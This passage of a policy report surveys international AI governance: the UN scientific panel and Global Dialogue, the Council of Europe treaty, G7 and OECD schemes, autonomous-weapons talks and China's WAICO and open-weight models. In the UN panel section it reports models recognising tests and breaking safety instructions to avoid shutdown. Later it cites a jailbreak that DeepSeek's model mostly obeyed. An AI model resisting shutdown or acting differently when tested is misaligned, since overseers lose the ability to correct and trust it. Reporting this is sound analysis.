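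More than 100 experts worked on the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel nominated by over thirty countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN (PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026)). The report makes no policy recommendations, which helps governments that disagree about regulation to support the same document but also means that it contains nothing for them to comply with.

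Its organisers wrote the second edition to inform the New Delhi summit. The Australian government republished International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), which found that companies were implementing their safety frameworks unevenly. Schwab and colleagues cite the 2026 edition as evidence that general-purpose models carry risks that narrower systems do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) in turn cites the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, so criticism of the companies' frameworks reaches governments through a report they commissioned themselves. That is a real use, but it gives officials better information and leaves developers free to ignore it. (The UN has since created a scientific panel of its own.)

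### The Hiroshima code

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, under Japan's presidency. Under the code, companies should assess and reduce risks, secure their models and disclose what the models can and cannot do. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a scheme in which companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they follow the code.

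The OECD's public list held 60 reports from about 44 organisations at the end of November 2026, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have reported at least once, but Meta and xAI are not on it. OECD (2026) names Mistral among more than fifty organisations that had promised to report under a revised questionnaire, but six months later its report was not on the list.

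Most of the participants, such as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, have nothing to do with frontier development. The OECD revised the questionnaire in May 2026 partly to attract smaller firms, so the number of participants is a poor measure of the scheme's influence over the largest ones. The OECD does not verify or screen the answers. The scheme's practical value is that OpenAI and Anthropic answer the same questions, which makes their answers easier to compare than two frameworks with different headings and vocabularies.

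By 2026 the G7 had shifted its attention from how companies behave to who gets access to their models. At the June summit in Evian, France, chief executives of frontier developers joined a working session with the leaders for the first time, according to the G7 Research Group. European leaders asked the United States to share its latest models, after new American export controls cut off some foreign users (The National, 2026). The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

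### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. The treaty requires states to make sure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Albania became the 21st signatory to the Council of Europe's AI treaty on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, while France and Germany take part through the EU, which signed as a single party. Signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty's duties. The treaty enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and a waiting period of three months or a little more (BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). By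 the end of June 2026 only the EU had ratified, so the treaty was not in force. The EU's ratification does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

Even if it enters into force, the treaty would require little of frontier developers. Its rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. The EU already meets much of what the treaty requires through its AI Act. American ratification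 would matter more, but nothing suggests that the Trump administration wants it.

Few countries outside Europe helped write the treaty. Schwab and colleagues count eleven non-member states in the negotiations, of which five were Latin American and the other six were rich. None of the eleven was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

### Texts from Southeast Asia, Africa and BRICS

Regional bodies in Southeast Asia and Africa have published their own non-binding documents on AI. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024, mostly for organisations that design or use AI in the region, and extended it to generative AI a year later. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, from July 2024, recommends that its member states build up skills, data, infrastructure and national rules. It places no duties on developers.

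The BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They want the UN at the centre of global AI governance, wider access to the technology, and fair payment for material that companies use in training. The statement contains no binding rule on payment, so each member would have to pass its own law. Such a rule would affect frontier developers directly, because training data is one of their main inputs.

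On the scale of evidence introduced at the start, these texts rate only as existing, since no frontier developer is known to have committed to anything because of them.

### Should the talks split in two?

In 2025, Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School and several co-authors proposed separating two topics that the summits now combine. A core group of leading AI states and companies would discuss the safety of advanced models, while an open forum would discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

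In Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*, Velasco argues that a state with frontier models has little reason to discuss their national security implications with a state that has none. Briefing every government on a new model that had shown signs of going rogue, for example, would make no sense. Developing countries are understandably more worried about access to AI than about catastrophe. Transformer adds that the smaller meetings at Bletchley and Seoul produced concrete commitments, and that the UN already offers a place for broad discussion.

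The obvious objection to Velasco's proposal is exclusion. Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa told Transformer that mainstream debates on AI safety had not adequately included expertise from the global south. Schwab and colleagues cite a similar criticism from Okolo and Raji. None of them was responding to Velasco specifically, but the proposal would formalise the arrangement they criticise. People in Nairobi, for example, would bear the risks of a model whose safety was discussed in a closed group without their government.

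A small group would also include the United States and China, the two states that find it hardest to agree, and having fewer countries present would not make their objections easier to resolve. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes.

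The Seoul summit is weaker evidence for the proposal than it seems. Its most concrete result was a set of promises that Britain and South Korea obtained from companies. China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement, yet Chinese companies signed the pledge. At Seoul, unlike at Paris, the host asked companies for one specific document by a specific date. A host could do that again at a large summit if it wanted to.

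Chatham House expects lasting international rules only after a crisis, once doing nothing is worse for governments than cooperating. One governance expert told Transformer that the summits should continue even when they achieve little, because governments will need a meeting that already exists if something terrible happens in 2029.

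## The United Nations: scientific assessment, dialogue and rules on weapons

The United Nations is a permanent forum of 193 member states, so it does not need a new host every year as the AI summits do. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly can set up new bodies and appoint people to them, but its resolutions on AI are only recommendations to governments. A UN treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so a state that hosts a frontier developer can stay out.

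The Security Council has debated AI several times since July 2023. It can bind every UN member state when it acts against a threat to peace, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. A binding rule for frontier developers would therefore need the consent of both the United States and China. In practice, this leaves the UN to study AI, bring governments together and draft texts.

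### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, which the United States had drafted, without a vote. That September, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they promised to create a scientific panel and a regular global discussion on AI. The Assembly established both on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, naming them the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and limiting them to non-military matters.

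Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted some say in how the panel was run and a bigger role in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed on keeping big technology companies at a distance. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so they passed a vague resolution that left those rules out.

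The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts*. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one. Oweke points out that four members work mainly for big American technology firms, which makes the panel's independence from the industry harder to guarantee.

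On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

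### What the panel reported

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The panel's job is to synthesise existing research, so it tested no models. It cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points on risk, but gives more space to health care, schools, farming and languages.

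One of the panel's most important findings is that developers hold most of the evidence about frontier models. They largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without independent assessment like that required for medicines and aircraft, assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

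Testing is also getting harder because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In laboratory experiments, some have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. There are not yet reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. The panel is sceptical of the usual remedy of having a person check an AI agent's work, because adding a reviewer at every step does not automatically improve the result. It suggests putting people where uncertainty is high and making oversight measurable, with clear expectations about when someone must intervene and whether they can reverse what the agent did.

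Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in all other countries combined. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

Some of these countries face risks that a developer in California could easily miss. Safeguards fail more often in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". A panel with members from Ethiopia and Uganda is more likely to point out such failures than one drawn mainly from rich countries.

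The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good rules but may get it too late to act. The panel's own figures soon became dated. In July it reported that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. In November METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months for its own, largely software tasks.

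The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes. It found that few of them measure whether they work in the real world and that evidence of their effectiveness "remains thin". So a government that wanted to follow the panel's science would not learn from it which rules to adopt.

The panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, but it sometimes does prescribe. For instance, it says companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers and governments.

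### How far the climate comparison goes

The obvious model for the panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which published its first report in 1990. Governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992, and later IPCC reports informed the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about two-thirds higher than in 1990. They might have been higher still without the treaties, but any reductions depended on decisions by governments and companies, which the reports could only inform.

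If the AI panel were as successful as the IPCC, it would supply the science for a treaty, but developers might still carry on much as before. Even that level of success would be difficult to achieve, for several reasons.

Governments help choose the IPCC's questions and approve its summaries line by line. This is slow, and a full cycle takes six or seven years, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it in negotiations. Governments don't approve the AI panel's text. The panel can therefore report every year, which it needs to do because the technology changes quickly, but governments have less reason to feel bound by its conclusions.

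The panel also has no power to demand evidence from the companies that build frontier models, which hold much of the best evidence about them. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's permission.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more encouraging precedent. It limited the chemicals that destroy ozone and required regular scientific assessments, which its members used to tighten the limits. Fairly few companies made those chemicals, much as only a few now train frontier models. But the assessments worked because the treaty already had limits to adjust, whereas the AI panel presents its findings to a Dialogue that cannot set limits.

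### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. Developing countries worry that they may never catch up, Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, says in allAfrica's version of a UN News interview. The governments' ranking makes sense for a country with few data centres and poor internet access, where falling behind is a more immediate problem than losing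 control of a model.

The difference matters because only governments vote at the UN. A majority of them would probably find it easier to agree on asking the United States and China for technology and training than on asking their developers to hold back a dangerous model. (The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they are a rough guide to opinion.)

The Geneva meeting made no binding decisions. Its formal result was a summary that the co-chairs published in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four "areas of emerging convergence" that they saw:

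- AI is promising for development, but countries must weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Closing the gaps in computing power, data and skills will take sustained investment.
- Human rights need protection throughout the life of an AI system, and children need it especially.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A developer could agree with all four without changing anything. Some civil society participants asked for the summary to go much further and include prohibitions on manipulative design, biometric mass surveillance, and AI that increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

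The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that their task is harder than their predecessors'. They must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Unlike a summary, which co-chairs can write on their own authority, an agreement needs governments to accept it. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue acknowledged that views still differed on the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance.

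### The American objection and the case for universal membership

The United States objects to both the panel and the Dialogue. Before the February vote, its representative called them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The representative also invoked American sovereignty and warned against stifling technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The American diplomat Lauren Lovelace said AI governance was not for the UN "to dictate", according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

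The Biden administration brought AI to the UN General Assembly in March 2024, but by September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, was telling the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can dictate anything, so the objection is wrong about their powers. It makes more sense as a worry about what might follow, because voluntary texts sometimes become law. California made safety frameworks compulsory about sixteen months after companies promised them at Seoul. If the United States thinks international rules would slow its companies down, it has a reason to object early.

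The United States voted against the panel but could not stop it, because no country has a veto in the General Assembly. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The panel's listed donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, so it does not depend on a voluntary American contribution. But it lacks American help in getting information from American developers.

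Supporters of the UN's role argue that the organization has a legitimacy no smaller group can match. The UN presents the Dialogue as the first forum on AI in which every country has a seat. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a response to growing inequalities of power between governments and between industry and the people its products affect. In February, Uruguay said on behalf of the developing countries' bloc that its members must have a fair part in shaping AI governance. Giving every country a seat answers the complaint that safety talks among a few states leave out countries that bear the risks.

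The UN includes nearly every country, but it represents the world's people imperfectly. Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, and many of the governments that vote were never freely elected. Taking part in UN talks in Geneva also gives a country no power over a company in San Francisco. The UN's legitimacy would become useful if many governments made the same safety test a condition of access to their markets. A developer would find it harder to dismiss the test as protectionism if the General Assembly had endorsed it, but no UN process has yet produced such a test.

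China has backed the panel and asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which fits what most governments said they wanted. It has also worked outside the UN, hosting the founding of a separate organisation, WAICO, in the same month as the Geneva meeting.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

Because the panel and the Dialogue exclude military AI, governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The treaty already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

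Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A remotely flown drone is not autonomous in this sense if a person chooses the targets, and some autonomous weapons use no AI. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that the existing laws of war apply to all autonomous weapons. For instance, an attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. No treaty specifies which autonomous weapons are forbidden.

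The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. They work by consensus, so a single state can block a decision that nearly everyone else supports (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The General Assembly needs only a majority, and it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024. In one of its committees, 163 states backed a call in October 2026 to negotiate an instrument, but neither vote obliged the objectors to agree to anything in Geneva.

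In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work with a report on the possible "elements" of an instrument on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the final version significantly watered down. The report left open whether the instrument would be binding.

A review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners wanted a treaty within a year.

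Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The word "develop" in the mandate was a compromise. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

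The decision leaves open the content of the rules as well as their legal force. Thöni expects the talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects and on those that target people directly. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, insists that a binding treaty is still possible. But any result still requires consensus, so one state could block it in 2028.

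The states that want a treaty could also negotiate one on their own, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.

Either kind of agreement would affect frontier developers only indirectly, because it would govern the weapons that armed forces build and use, many of which don't need a frontier model. A company that sells models to a defence ministry might have to show that a weapon using its model behaves predictably, or might lose the ministry as a customer for some uses, but it could still train any model it liked.

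### Has any developer changed course?

No frontier developer is publicly known to have changed a model, a test or a release because of the UN's panel, Dialogue or weapons talks. The panel first met in March 2026 and the Dialogue in July, so this is weak evidence about their future influence. The panel mentions that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but the companies set those thresholds themselves.

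The UN has had slightly more success in getting commitments. In February 2024 Microsoft and seven other companies, including Lenovo and Salesforce, signed an agreement with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. They promised to apply UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI when they design and use AI systems. Microsoft already had its own rules on responsible AI, so it is hard to tell whether the agreement added anything.

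The UN text with the clearest effect on a frontier model is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948. In 2023 Anthropic published the principles it used to train its Claude models, several of which it had based on the declaration. No UN body had asked it to do this. Anthropic explained that people from different legal and cultural backgrounds had drafted the declaration, which made it one of the most representative statements of human values the company could find.

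## China: a new international organisation, aid and open-weight models

China supports the UN's scientific panel but is also building its own organisation. Nine days after the Global Dialogue closed in Geneva, 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign the founding treaty of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Beijing is offering developing countries training and equipment, and Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download and keep. The treaty is the most formal of these efforts, but the free models have so far had much more effect on other developers.

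### From a speech to a treaty

Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It is a short, non-binding statement of principles: every country should have an equal right to develop and use AI, people should stay in control of it, and governments should match their testing to the level of risk. China also used it to object to exclusive groups of states and to unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, a complaint aimed at American chip controls.

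In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The same day, the conference issued the *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025), which describes AI as a potential "international public good". Its thirteen points include common technical standards, open-source software, computing infrastructure and safety testing, but it sets no deadlines or penalties for companies. The Trump administration also wanted other countries to build on American technology, and three days earlier it had published its own action plan, which aimed to export chips, models and software to allies.

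For almost a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi then signed for China at a ceremony on 16 July 2026, which the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended.

### What WAICO is for

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation with its seat in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO's stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту* reports that Kazakhstan's government said in its own summary that the organisation deals only with civilian AI.

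WAICO's three main functions are harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a body that links the communications authorities of post-Soviet states. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says WAICO will also help members align their national strategies and run joint research and teaching projects.

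None of these tasks involves inspecting a developer, approving a model or imposing a fine. WAICO is most likely to gain real influence through standards. If members made a WAICO standard part of their government purchasing rules, a developer would have to meet it to sell to them, and a Chinese company that had helped draft it would have a head start. How far China could steer such a standard depends on how the members vote and who pays the staff, but the official summaries cover neither.

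WAICO is not a UN agency, and sources present its relation to the UN differently. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which draws on the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes it as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. According to Klerk.ru's account of the treaty, the organisation relies on the UN as its central platform. Guterres seems to have seen no conflict, and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He said in the same speech that every nation needs a seat at the table, but about four-fifths of the UN's members have not joined WAICO.

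China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November in a one-sentence decision, reprinted in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). The foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed a decree accepting the treaty later that month, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (18 November).

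It is uncertain whether the treaty is in force. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the starting date for both the agreement and the Russian decree. That date is more plausible for the decree, because the first ratification had come less than three weeks earlier and few other states are likely to have ratified by then.

WAICO's public record so far consists almost entirely of signatures and ratifications. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was still talking about preparations and getting the organisation running, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). On the four-level scale, WAICO exists, but no frontier developer is known to have promised or changed anything because of it.

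### Who joined and who stayed out

RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) names the 29 original signatories. Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
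| --- | --- | --- |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

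The table does not include the United States, Japan, India, Britain, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates or any EU country. So apart from China, WAICO has almost none of the states that own large amounts of compute or make the machines and chips behind it.

India's absence is the most revealing, because India often joins China in groups without Western members, such as BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security and economic bloc. But the SCO leaders' declaration on AI cooperation, as reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, lists nine member states and not India. All nine have signed the WAICO agreement.

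It would be a mistake to read the table as a list of China's allies, though. Kenya also belongs to the international network of AI testing institutes that Britain co-ordinates, and Brazil has drafted binding duties for developers that owe more to Brussels than to Beijing. Serbia wants to join the EU. For governments like these, membership costs little and may bring something useful. Kazakhstan, for one, said it wanted access to other countries' experience and a smaller technological gap. (It put the draft agreement out for public comment until 15 July, the day before the signing, so the comments can't have had much influence.)

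### Training places and weather warnings

Xi opened the 2026 conference the day after the signing and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. According to China Economic Review, he also pledged to set up centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union, ASEAN and the League of Arab States. China will help 30 countries use Mazu, a Chinese early-warning system for dangerous weather.

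Five thousand is a small number. Spread over the 134 countries in the UN's developing-country bloc, it comes to

5,000 ÷ 134 ÷ 5 ≈ 7.5 people per country per year.

Seven trained people would be a real improvement for a ministry in Lesotho with no AI specialists, but in Indonesia nobody outside the ministry would notice the difference. The courses may matter more because they familiarise officials with Chinese models and cloud services, which those officials will probably find easier to buy later. Other countries' training programmes have the same effect.

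The timing suggests that governments did not simply join in exchange for aid. Twenty-nine had signed before Xi announced the package, though diplomats may well have told them about it beforehand. The next eight signed after the announcement, all within two days, which looks more like a rush to meet a deadline for founding membership than eight separate reactions to an offer of training. A better test would be whether the training places and the Mazu systems go mostly to members.

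There is even less sign that China bought votes at the UN. More than 140 states co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building in July 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. Developing countries had wanted this kind of help for years, so China may simply have proposed what they already supported.

### What a free model carries abroad

When Moonshot or Alibaba publishes a model's weights, a company in Nairobi can run the model on its own machines without paying the developer, sending it data or fearing that it will cut off access. Secure access became a stronger selling point after the American export controls of June 2026.

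Chinese models had slightly overtaken American ones in downloads from Hugging Face by August 2025. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because one firm may download the same file hundreds of times and another may serve a million customers from a single copy. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated the market share of DeepSeek's chatbot at 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia, and found that its use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. All three countries joined WAICO, but people there had little choice of chatbot because the main American services were not available.

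Many American companies choose Chinese weights even though they have alternatives. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees reported that both start-ups and large companies were adopting them, and named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) summarises their findings. The chairs say companies use the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. They call the trend a security risk that would take years to undo, and want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and build up American open models. Politicians who want restrictions have a reason to exaggerate the dependence, but the chairs' explanation for it is more believable because it is unflattering to the American industry.

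A company that runs a Chinese open-weight model itself sends no data to China and can't lose access to the model, which removes two common worries. It still depends on the developer for the next version. It also inherits whatever the developer trained into the model, which nobody can yet reliably detect by examining the weights.

Some of this inheritance is political. DeepSeek's R1 model avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings or gave the Chinese government's line on them, even when people ran it outside China. Users can change this by retraining the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 on answers about some 300 censored topics and published the result. Few users will go to that trouble, and a shop in Lusaka that wants help with its invoices has no reason to, so users usually keep the default.

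Weak safeguards spread in the same way. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The centre belongs to a department that promotes American technology, and DeepSeek has since updated its models, but the gap is too wide to dismiss on those grounds.

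Moonshot, by contrast, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal eliminated about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain the new model would otherwise have made. The rest of its hacking ability presumably comes from general programming skill, which no developer would want to remove.

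Removing data does have one advantage for a model that anyone can modify. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models without material relevant to biological weapons, then tried to train them on it. These models resisted retraining far better than models trained only to refuse. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a hacking agent can usually look up the information it needs.

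The weights became public on 4 November, and by 3 December the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). So a Chinese company's decision about training data now affects what thousands of foreign businesses can do with their copies. This is a change in a model, the highest of the four levels, but there is no public evidence that any government asked for it.

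Chinese open models have also changed what an American frontier developer releases. In August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019. Sam Altman told CNBC that without them the world would mostly have built on Chinese open-source models, and that this was "a factor in our decision". An executive's statement that a foreign cause influenced a decision is better evidence than exists for most cases in this field, although Altman had an interest in presenting the release as a service to the United States. The cause he named was competition from Chinese companies rather than anything Beijing had negotiated.

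### What Chinese law requires at home

Chinese developers that serve the Chinese public work under stricter rules than American developers. Since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register before launching it in mainland China.

Under a national standard, the developer prepares by checking its training data and testing the model for 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and the theft of business secrets. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of the test questions on sensitive subjects that it ought to answer. This second requirement keeps developers from passing the first with a chatbot that refuses everything.

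Most of the 31 risks are about what a chatbot tells the public. They have little to do with the main focus of the EU's rules for the most advanced models, which is whether a model could help build a weapon or escape from a test environment.

The registration rule does not apply to a model that a company offers only to users abroad. What the domestic rules do to a foreign user's copy depends on the stage at which the company complies:

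| How the company complies in China | Does it affect a copy used abroad? |
| --- | --- |
| Removing banned material from the training data | Yes, the model never learned it |
| Training the model to refuse questions | Yes, until someone retrains it |
| Filtering questions and answers in the app | No, the filter stays on the company's servers |
| Labelling AI-generated text and images | Only if whoever runs the copy adds the labels |
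| Registering the service before launch | No |

China has therefore exported some of its content rules without trying to, because it is cheaper for developers to produce one set of weights than two. EU rules spread abroad in a similar way, known as the Brussels effect. Foreign users might most appreciate the labelling rules, in force since September 2025, but these are among the easiest to leave behind. They require a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file's data, and both are added by the service that produces the content rather than by the weights.

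Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. *网络安全法完成修改* (Wang and Xing, 2025) explains that they commit the state to support AI research, training data and computing power, and also to improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. These commitments are all in the same clause, which doesn't set a test for developers to pass. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

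The government had already put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 without producing one, so the timing is uncertain. The law will matter to people outside China mainly if it covers the publication of model weights. If developers had to test a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing it, foreign users would benefit. A law that applies only once a service opens to the Chinese public would add little to existing rules.

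### Talks with the United States

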